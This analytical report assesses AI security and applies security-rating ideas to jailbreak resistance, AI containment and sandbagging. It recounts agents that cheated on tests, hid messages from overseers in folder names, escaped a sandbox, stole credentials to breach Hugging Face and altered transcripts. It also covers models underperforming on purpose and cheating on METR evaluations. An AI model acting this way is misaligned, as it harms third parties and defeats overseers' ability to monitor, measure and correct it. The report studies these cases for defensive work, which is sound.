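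RAND has since extended the scheme to the design knowledge behind AI models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 attack methods and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights. Its framework describes the protection that would probably be necessary against a given attacker, but someone first has to decide which attacker to plan for.

Developers can decide which attackers to defend against in their published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and would need stronger protection. Developers can add the class of attacker that the protection must stop, for example "once a model can do this, its weights must be safe from organised criminals".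 Outsiders could check this more easily than a promise of strong security.

In practice, the rules give developers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow them all to lower their standards together.

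### Expert hours against misuse safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in some area, such as biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, but that finding one had come to take longer. An expert needed 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

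The factor of 40 compares different kinds of work. The expert found and applied an already public weakness on the older system, but had to develop a new attack on the newer one. In the smartcard table's terms, the 10 minutes were mostly exploitation and the 7 hours mostly identification. This is good evidence that the newer system's developer had closed the known routes. But if somebody published the new attack, the next person might also need only minutes.

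The seven-hour figure also applies to only one category of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break. More capable models were hardly more resistant. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

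Developers publish similar figures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how paid testers fared against successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, filters that check conversations for dangerous content. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A break counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

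| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours, average of the 4 that answered everything |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100 hours, for the only one that answered everything |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours, average of all 5 |

Breaks per query applies the measure that Littlewood and colleagues proposed, with queries as the unit of effort. By this measure, the two newer filters were equally strong and about twice as strong as the old ones. Measured in hours of effort, the single filter looks three times as strong as the two-stage one, but the hours are averages over different kinds of success, and one of those averages is based on a single case.

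The counts are also small. If the single filter had been no better than the earlier filters, 226,000 queries would have produced about 4.2 breaks on average, with about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer. The two-stage filter had a similar rate, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

The reported hours include only testers who succeeded, so 27 hours does not mean that someone who works that long will probably succeed. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers tried a later version for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

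### Reward programmes

Anthropic ran an early version of this test as a bug bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to win up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions, on which about 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. No one succeeded in the first five days, but then four participants got the system to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

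By the constant-rate formula from the section on operating time, the system had only a 45 per cent chance of surviving another 3,700 hours after 3,000 without a break, so its failure was not very surprising. The two tests were not identical, though. Anthropic notes that the public challenge was easier than a real attack would be, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week.

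The prizes came to about $15 per hour of participants' time, much less than skilled testers usually earn. Many participants presumably took part out of interest or for recognition. Criminals seeking a different reward might spend more or less time, so the time people spend trying to win a prize is a poor guide to how long a real attacker would spend.

OpenAI has raised its rewards for jailbreaks. For GPT-5, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical weapons, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. For GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), it offered $25,000 for only five questions, which should be easier unless the questions were harder. In July, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the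 programme permanent but private. Applicants must describe their experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The July announcement doesn't state how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won the earlier rewards, so outsiders can't treat $50,000 as a lower bound on the cost to break. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It describes Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks as unpaid but more open, because anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

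In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI reports running 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks produced none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost of finding one for those models above $14,200.

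That bound is somewhat too high even for this method. If a search costs $14,200 and finds nothing, the true success rate could still be about three in every 1,500 attacks, which would make the expected cost about $4,700. A better method might cost even less, and FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". But the gap between the models is too large for chance to explain. FAR.AI also points out that someone refused by one model can turn to another. A person who only wants harmful help therefore needs only enough effort to break the easiest sufficiently capable model.

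### From hours to expected successes

Whether seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle depends on who wants the information and how long they would otherwise need to get it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to calculate how much such effort would hinder an attacker. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

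Experts first estimate how many people try each year (a), how much damage an average success does (D), how the time people are willing to spend is distributed (f), and the chance p(t) that someone succeeds after spending time t. The expected yearly damage is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world without the AI model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

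Testing supplies the cost of getting past the safeguards. Let E(r) be the time a person needs to get r harmful requests answered despite the safeguards, and let Q be the number of requests he would otherwise make per day. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre is the chance of success with an unprotected model and p_post the chance with the protected one. In words, safeguards don't change how far a given number of answers takes him, but he needs longer to get them.

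Suppose that 100 people try to misuse an AI model each year, and that each request takes them one day of work without safeguards and three days with them. Sixty days of work with safeguards then achieve what 20 days would achieve without them. These numbers are invented.

| Days a person will spend | People | Chance without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
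| 60 | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 180 | 10 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |

The safeguards cut the number of successes the model adds each year from 6.4 to 0.8, a reduction of seven eighths. The protected model still doubles the number of successes compared with having no model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each success does and on the threshold the developer has set.

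The result changes if the effort is needed only once, as with a universal jailbreak, which may take a long time to find but then works for every request. Suppose an expert needs 7 hours to find one and a novice needs 50 times as long, or about 44 working days. People willing to spend 20 days would give up before finding one, but those willing to spend 180 days would have 136 left. Interpolating from the table gives them about a 23 per cent chance of success, so these ten people alone account for about 2.3 successes. If novices were as quick as the expert, they would lose only a day, and the total would be about 7, almost as if there were no safeguards. One figure in hours is therefore not enough to rate the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues record how many requests each tester completes over time, and add time whenever the developer would have banned the tester's account.

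### Skill, copying and sudden change

The safety case requires testers who are more competent on average than the novices, but novices differ. Suppose one of the ten most persistent people in the example can get past the safeguards almost at once. His chance of success rises from 10 to 30 per cent, which adds 0.2 to the yearly total of 1.6. If he publishes his method and it works for everyone, the total rises to 7.2. In this example, sharing a method therefore does far more damage than differences in skill, for the same reason that an attacker can recover the cost of one exploit by using it on many victims.

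Clymer and colleagues try to allow for this by continuing to test after release. Testers keep searching for jailbreaks, monitor the places where people share them, and can buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In the example, a month at the unprotected rate would add (7.2 − 1.6)/12, or about 0.5 expected successes.

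The real increase would probably be slower, since the attempts take weeks or months. When a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards in a simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, and they concede that it wouldn't work for harms that take only days to cause. They call the calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. It also depends on the developer learning of a jailbreak that its finder may prefer to keep secret.

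Safeguards can also change for reasons that hours of testing don't capture. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model because it had learned of a narrow jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

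According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

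The thousands of hours of testing measured resistance to universal jailbreaks, but the government acted on a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic then changed the filters that had been tested. The new filters may well be stronger, but under UL's rule for safes they would need a new listing.

Anthropic is now drafting a severity score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. The last two resemble factors in a Common Criteria attack-potential table. The first two measure what the attacker gains, which Common Criteria leaves out of its points. The Amazon finding would have scored low on added capability if Anthropic's tests were right. That criterion also makes the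 score depend on other companies' products, so an unchanged jailbreak would be rated less severe whenever a weaker model gained the same capability.

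## When the system under assessment may itself be the attacker

Safeguards against misuse and theft protect a model from outsiders, but developers now also have to protect other people from the model itself. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, may break into a system that nobody told it to attack. The model is then the attacker, and the assessment should rate its containment: the closed environment, or sandbox, in which it runs, the network connections and passwords it has, and the monitoring of what it does.

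### An attacker whose strength changes with the model

An attack rating compares two quantities. Let d be the points that the easiest successful attack on a product needs, and a the most points that the assumed attacker can manage. The product passes if

d > a.

In Common Criteria, the security target's author decides how capable an attacker the product must resist before the laboratory starts work. The evaluator only has to find how capable an attacker would need to be to break the product, and doesn't need to study any real attacker. Changing the product doesn't change the attacker capability assumed in the security target.

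If the attacker is a model M inside its containment, the condition becomes d > a(M). Suppose the easiest way out of a sandbox scores 22 points and the current model can manage attacks scoring up to 17. If the next model can manage 24, the sandbox stops meeting the condition as soon as the developer starts running that model.

A developer whose own model may be the attacker knows exactly when that attacker changes, whereas a manufacturer seldom learns when outside attackers get stronger. The developer can also test the model, which no laboratory can do with a burglar or an intelligence agency, although the result is only useful if the model performs as well as it can.

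The points also lose some of their meaning. An attack that needs an expert earns 6 points because few attackers are experts. That rarity doesn't matter when the one known attacker is a model that is already inside, since every copy of it has the same skill. A direct test of whether this model can get out, with the access and tools it has, is therefore more informative than a point total. The five factors are still a useful list of what such a test should cover.

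### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a specified vulnerability and must produce a working exploit. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents had no direct connection to the Internet, but they could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

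Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory by creating folders with the message in the name. They then used flaws in Artifactory to reach the Internet, where they found passwords and access tokens that users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed. They used these credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's own computers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle its datasets and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

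Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI didn't work out that the agents were its own until 20 July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and cooperation and didn't intend to release. Some also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

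*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. After six days at OpenAI, they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

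### Time, expertise and knowledge

| Factor | Attacker from outside | AI system inside its containment |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | the working hours of a person or team | as many copies as the developer runs, day and night |
| Expertise | a grade that the evaluator assumes | the model's measured capability |
| Knowledge of the target | whatever has leaked or the developer has shared | whatever the training text and earlier runs contained |
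| Window of opportunity | how long the attacker can reach the product | how long, and where, the developer lets the model run |
| Equipment | what the attacker can buy or rent | the tools, passwords and computing that the developer supplies |

A thousand copies of the system running for a day do 24,000 hours of work, which would take one person about twelve years. The general table in Common Criteria gives 0 points to an attack that takes a day and 19 to one that takes twelve years. The more accurate score depends on how well the attack can be divided among the copies.

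The work of the July attack could be divided fairly well among agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. But copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand experts with different training.

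ExploitGym was supposed to measure the expertise factor. The research model did most of the damage even though it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer can't infer a model's strength from another model of similar size. ExploitGym also scores exploits for a specified vulnerability, whereas the agents got out by finding unknown flaws in other software and pooling stolen passwords.

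Measuring a model's expertise also creates a danger, because evaluators remove safeguards and allow long runs to get its best performance, and this is when the model is most able to do harm. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the message board. Smartcard laboratories don't have this problem because the cards they test don't attack them.

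A model may know a good deal about its containment, because its training text can include papers and manuals that describe sandboxes, monitoring and tests. In July the agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they inferred from the published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their logs and reject any answer not obtained through the specified vulnerability. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

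Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a Common Criteria rating, needing secret design information can add as many as 11 points to the difficulty of an attack, but in this case the lack of that information seems to have been a reason to attack.

Training can also give a model practice. ENISA's rules for hardware devices list access to samples and the window of opportunity as separate factors, and training runs are rather like samples. The research model was trained while agents could use Artifactory as a message board and a route to the Internet. After OpenAI closed those routes, agents running that model found new ones.

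One model's findings can also help another model. On 19 July, agents running a different model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. In the smartcard table, this would count as exploitation.

### Access and tools that the developer grants

Opportunity and equipment should be easier to limit for a model than for an outside attacker, because the developer decides how long the model runs, which computers it can reach and which passwords it gets. A bank can't control how many of its cards a criminal buys or how good his laser is. In the general table, an attack with no window of opportunity is not exploitable at all, and a developer could remove that window by disconnecting the network.

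OpenAI had only partly used this power. Many workloads shared one set of Artifactory credentials. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

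Artifactory then broke down under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it, stopped giving new workloads the shared credentials and blocked the known routes. The new version came online early on 6 July, and an agent reached an outside website less than 48 hours later. The incident is evidence both that OpenAI had granted too much access and that blocking the known routes was not enough.

The agents also expanded their access. They began with ordinary programming tools, and by the end they were using a public service for testing web requests, another that takes screenshots of web pages, a customer's program on a third company's cloud, and Hugging Face's servers. The tools a developer supplies limit only the start of an attack, because if the first step succeeds, the model can use whatever it finds next.

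After July, OpenAI moved risky workloads into virtual machines, put two independent layers of network controls around them and expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though such estimates are easier to make in hindsight.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, gives some evidence of how the stricter limits performed. The complaint alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. If that is right, the stricter limits did not prevent an escape, but they helped to end it in hours, compared with twelve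 days in July.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports a claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

A containment rating should therefore be based on the access the model can actually get, which may be much more than the developer intended. Finding out requires someone to attack the containment. OpenAI plans to have its own models do this regularly, which is cheap and thorough, but a model that was trying to escape could not be trusted to report the weaknesses it found.

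### Comparison with human insiders

Organisations already plan for attackers who work for them. RAND's Security Level 3 for protecting model weights covers insiders. The usual precautions are to limit what each employee can reach, require two people for dangerous actions and keep logs. Organisations can apply all of these to AI systems too, but they don't work equally well.

Suppose one employee in 100 is disloyal. If two people must approve a dangerous action, and their loyalties are independent, both will be disloyal about once in 10,000 cases. If a model is equally likely to be disloyal, requiring approval from two copies leaves the risk close to one in 100, because they come from the same training and would probably make the same choice. A human insider who tried to recruit hundreds of colleagues would run a high risk of being reported. In July about 700 agents joined the attack, and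 Wijk and colleagues quote reasoning in which agents recognised that it was outside their tasks and joined anyway.

Deterrence is also different when the attacker is an AI system. The thief in Schechter and Smith's model weighs what he can steal against the chance of conviction, but it is unclear what would replace a fine or prison for an AI system.

However, a developer can examine a model in ways that no employer can examine an employee. The developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, read its written reasoning and look for the training that produced a particular behavior. OpenAI did some of this after July and found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

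### Capability thresholds as the assumed attacker

Developers could answer that the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks are already equivalent to the assumed attacker. Whoever writes a security target doesn't know how strong real attackers are either, and has to assume a strength. A developer can do better by measuring the attacker directly and repeating the measurement for each new model.

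The framework would pair each capability threshold with containment that should hold against a model at that level. For example, once a model can find unknown flaws in ordinary network software, the developer could run it only where it can't reach any such software.

OpenAI's research model broke out while the company was measuring it. If a developer strengthens containment only after a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the test itself runs under the weaker containment. The developer could avoid this by treating every untested model as if it had already crossed the next threshold, but then it would no longer be relying on the measurement.

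### A margin above measured capability

Developers who do this are assuming an attacker stronger than any they have measured. This is generally reasonable, because a test shows what a model did with the time and instructions it had, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Cryptographers likewise choose keys longer than the known attacks require, and for its top security level RAND assumes attackers whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge.

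Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests its models every six months and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months. By the next test, its newest model could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). If better instructions and tools would double that length again, the containment should be designed to hold against a model that can complete tasks almost six times as long as the last test showed.

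For a cipher, a sixfold margin requires less than three extra bits of key. Containment has no comparable unit, so nobody can say what would make a sandbox six times as strong. A margin based on single agents would also ignore cooperation between agents. ExploitGym was meant to measure agents in isolation, but the attacker in July was a group of hundreds.

A developer who can't calculate the margin can still use hard barriers. A sandbox with no network connection should contain even a model sixty times as capable, unless the sandbox itself has a flaw. OpenAI's new design goes partway towards this by allowing for the possibility that an attacker already controls any one workload, service or machine. But an agent without a network connection is less useful, because it can't install packages or look things up. OpenAI says its earlier rules were a compromise between security and usefulness, based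 on its understanding of the threat at the time.

### Evidence about the system's aims

A sceptic could object that thresholds and margins both ignore the attacker's motivation, without which an effort rating means little. An evaluator can leave motivation out of the points only because the manufacturer already considered it when choosing the AVA_VAN level. If a developer instead assumes that a model will attack as hard as it can, a system that would never attack gets the same rating as an equally skilled one that would attack at the first chance. Hospitals can't protect patients by making them harder to kill, so they vet their surgeons.

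The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's preliminary finding, after the incident, that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's public products. Their skill presumably changed much less, so a rating based on capability would not have reflected most of the difference.

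OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators in such cases to establish whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether copies colluded, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and which training runs reinforced the behaviour.

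Evidence of this kind is hard to get, even after the fact. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. These accounts overlap, but they lead to different predictions about the agents' next actions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but the agents had been trying to tamper with such records. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

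A low tendency to attack is also less reassuring when a developer runs many copies. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would still leave about seven. Those seven might never have found one another, but one agent alone found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them where all the others could use them.

For now, a developer has better reason to rely on strong containment than on evidence about a system's aims. The developer can attack its own sandbox to learn something about how likely an escape attempt is to succeed. OpenAI's evidence about how likely a system is to make an attempt comes largely from preliminary experiments on a single test.

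## Measuring a capability that the system could conceal

A developer who matches containment to a model's capability has to know how capable the model is. Passing a test shows that a model can do at least what the test required. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have failed on purpose. Researchers call deliberate failure sandbagging, and they call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation.

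### The gap between a score and an ability

Let c be the best a model can do on some task, s its test score, and T the level at which the developer needs stronger containment. If the model earns its score honestly, s can't be higher than c, so a score above T shows that the model has crossed the threshold. A score below T is reassuring only if the developer can also limit the gap g = c − s, because the condition that matters is

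s + g < T.

If T is a pass rate of 50 per cent and the model passes 20 per cent of the tests, the developer needs a reason to believe that better elicitation would add less than 30 percentage points. The margin in the previous section, which allowed for better instructions and tools, was a guess at how much better elicitation would add.

Running more tests doesn't help much with g. If a model fails 300 times out of 300, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1 per cent, but that estimate holds outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests can't set an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. The same problem arose with a Google DeepMind safety case, in which the company argued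 that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims covertly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that DeepMind offered no proof that the model had not sandbagged, and that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes decision to deploy.

Schechter's prices have a similar asymmetry, since a completed sale limits the cost to break and an unclaimed reward proves little.

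*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that a claim about a model's abilities describes only one way of testing it if the claim leaves out the prompts and tools.

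### Further training as a ceiling

Researchers can estimate the gap between the ability a model shows and the ability it has by training it a little further on the task (fine-tuning). If its score barely improves, it probably isn't hiding the ability. To test this method, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On programming and maths problems, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, the models never recovered their full performance.

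Training on poorer examples recovered less of the hidden capability. When the examples were a weaker model's answers, scores rose above the weaker model's own but often stayed far below the hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, so those results were less reassuring than they looked.

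When evaluators have no correct examples but can tell whether an answer is right, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own good answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in maths, where the models gave too few right answers to reward.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), who tried several elicitation methods on password-locked models, including showing the model worked examples, training it not to refuse and training it on correct answers. The training methods generally worked best.

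Jang and colleagues then asked whether a model could resist the training itself. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, to underperform only in certain contexts. On one programming benchmark, it passed about 65 per cent of the tests normally and about 20 per cent when underperforming. Reinforcement learning didn't close this gap in the version trained most strongly to underperform. Fine-tuning on correct answers closed it in about 100 steps. The answers came from a smaller model, but they were good enough because the researchers had kept only the good ones.

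Using further training to find the upper limit of a system's ability assumes that evaluators have correct examples of the task. They can get these for exploits that experts already know how to write, but not for an ability that exceeds what any human can demonstrate. The examples may also have to come from the same task that is being measured. In Greenblatt's experiments, training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others too, but in a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, training on other tasks didn't help with a model that underperformed on only one kind.

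The method also assumes that the model can't tell training from real use. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested elicitation with supervisors much weaker than the model. According to The Decoder, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99 per cent of the model's full performance. When the model could recognise whether it was in training, the share recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88 to 36 per cent on maths and from 99 to 60 per cent on science.

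### Comparison with a weaker model

Evaluators can also compare a suspect model with a weaker one they trust. The trusted model shows what honest failure looks like, so unusual failures in the suspect model should stand out.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams in which the UK AI Security Institute tested this and other methods. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test, and three were harmless but had been altered, for example to switch languages occasionally. The other team, the auditors, had to find the models that sandbagged. They could compare each model with a small trusted model, and at first they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but not train the models.

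After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average. They thought all three harmless models were probably sandbagging, and were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, which was in fact a sandbagger.

The auditors' comparisons with the trusted model contributed to these mistakes. One harmless model was a copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to perform better, and gave a 95 per cent chance that it was sandbagging. The small trusted model scored a surprising 97 per cent on noughts and crosses, which made larger honest models look as if they were holding back. Different prompts also worked for different models, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much a prompt should help an honest one.

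The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could train the models. They judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example raised one sandbagger's scores so much that they identified it with confidence. They ran out of time to try this in the area where the other sandbagger was weak. A later check showed that it would have raised the score there by 35 points. The password raised that model's score by only 13 points, so treating the 35 points as a measure of concealment would have greatly overestimated it. Training also raised some harmless models' scores by about 10 points.

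Further training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who only wants a safe estimate of c can use the higher score without knowing whether the model had been sandbagging. An auditor who has to decide whether it was needs more evidence than the higher score.

The contest had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, which is too few to estimate an error rate. The auditors also spent 240 hours, about half the three person-months that ENISA expects for a new smartcard chip. But the models' builders were trying to defeat the auditors, which may have made the sandbagging harder to find than if it had arisen by accident. Jang and colleagues' automated monitors reliably separated deliberately underperforming models from genuinely weak ones, but this was much easier because the underperforming models spelled out their intentions in their written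 reasoning.

Comparing a model with a weaker one assumes that honest models of different sizes fail in similar ways, and that a model that resembles the weaker one is equally weak. The contest's results contradicted both assumptions. Weaker models were more useful as teachers, as long as someone could check their answers.

Clinicians who suspect a patient of feigning memory loss can compare the patient's score on a multiple-choice test with chance. Someone who doesn't know the answers should still get some right by luck, so a score far below chance suggests that the patient knows them and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform, and their scores did not fall below chance. A score far below chance would be evidence of sandbagging, but a low score that isn't below chance doesn't rule it out.

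### One model, three time horizons

The condition s ≤ c also assumes that a model gets its score by doing the task. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows as cheating. In one task, the model accessed hidden code that contained the expected answer.

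| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as in the previous section's example, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

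The first figure is the closest to a lower bound, because it credits the model only with tasks it completed by the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. Counting cheating as success measures a different ability, but one that matters to a developer worried about containment, because finding weaknesses in a test environment is similar to finding them in a sandbox.

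METR could make these three calculations only because it had detected the cheating. The UK AI Security Institute checks transcripts by hand to make sure cheating hasn't inflated its published results. It knows of no model that has cheated without being caught, but nobody could know of a case the reviewers missed.

### Extrapolation from compute

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

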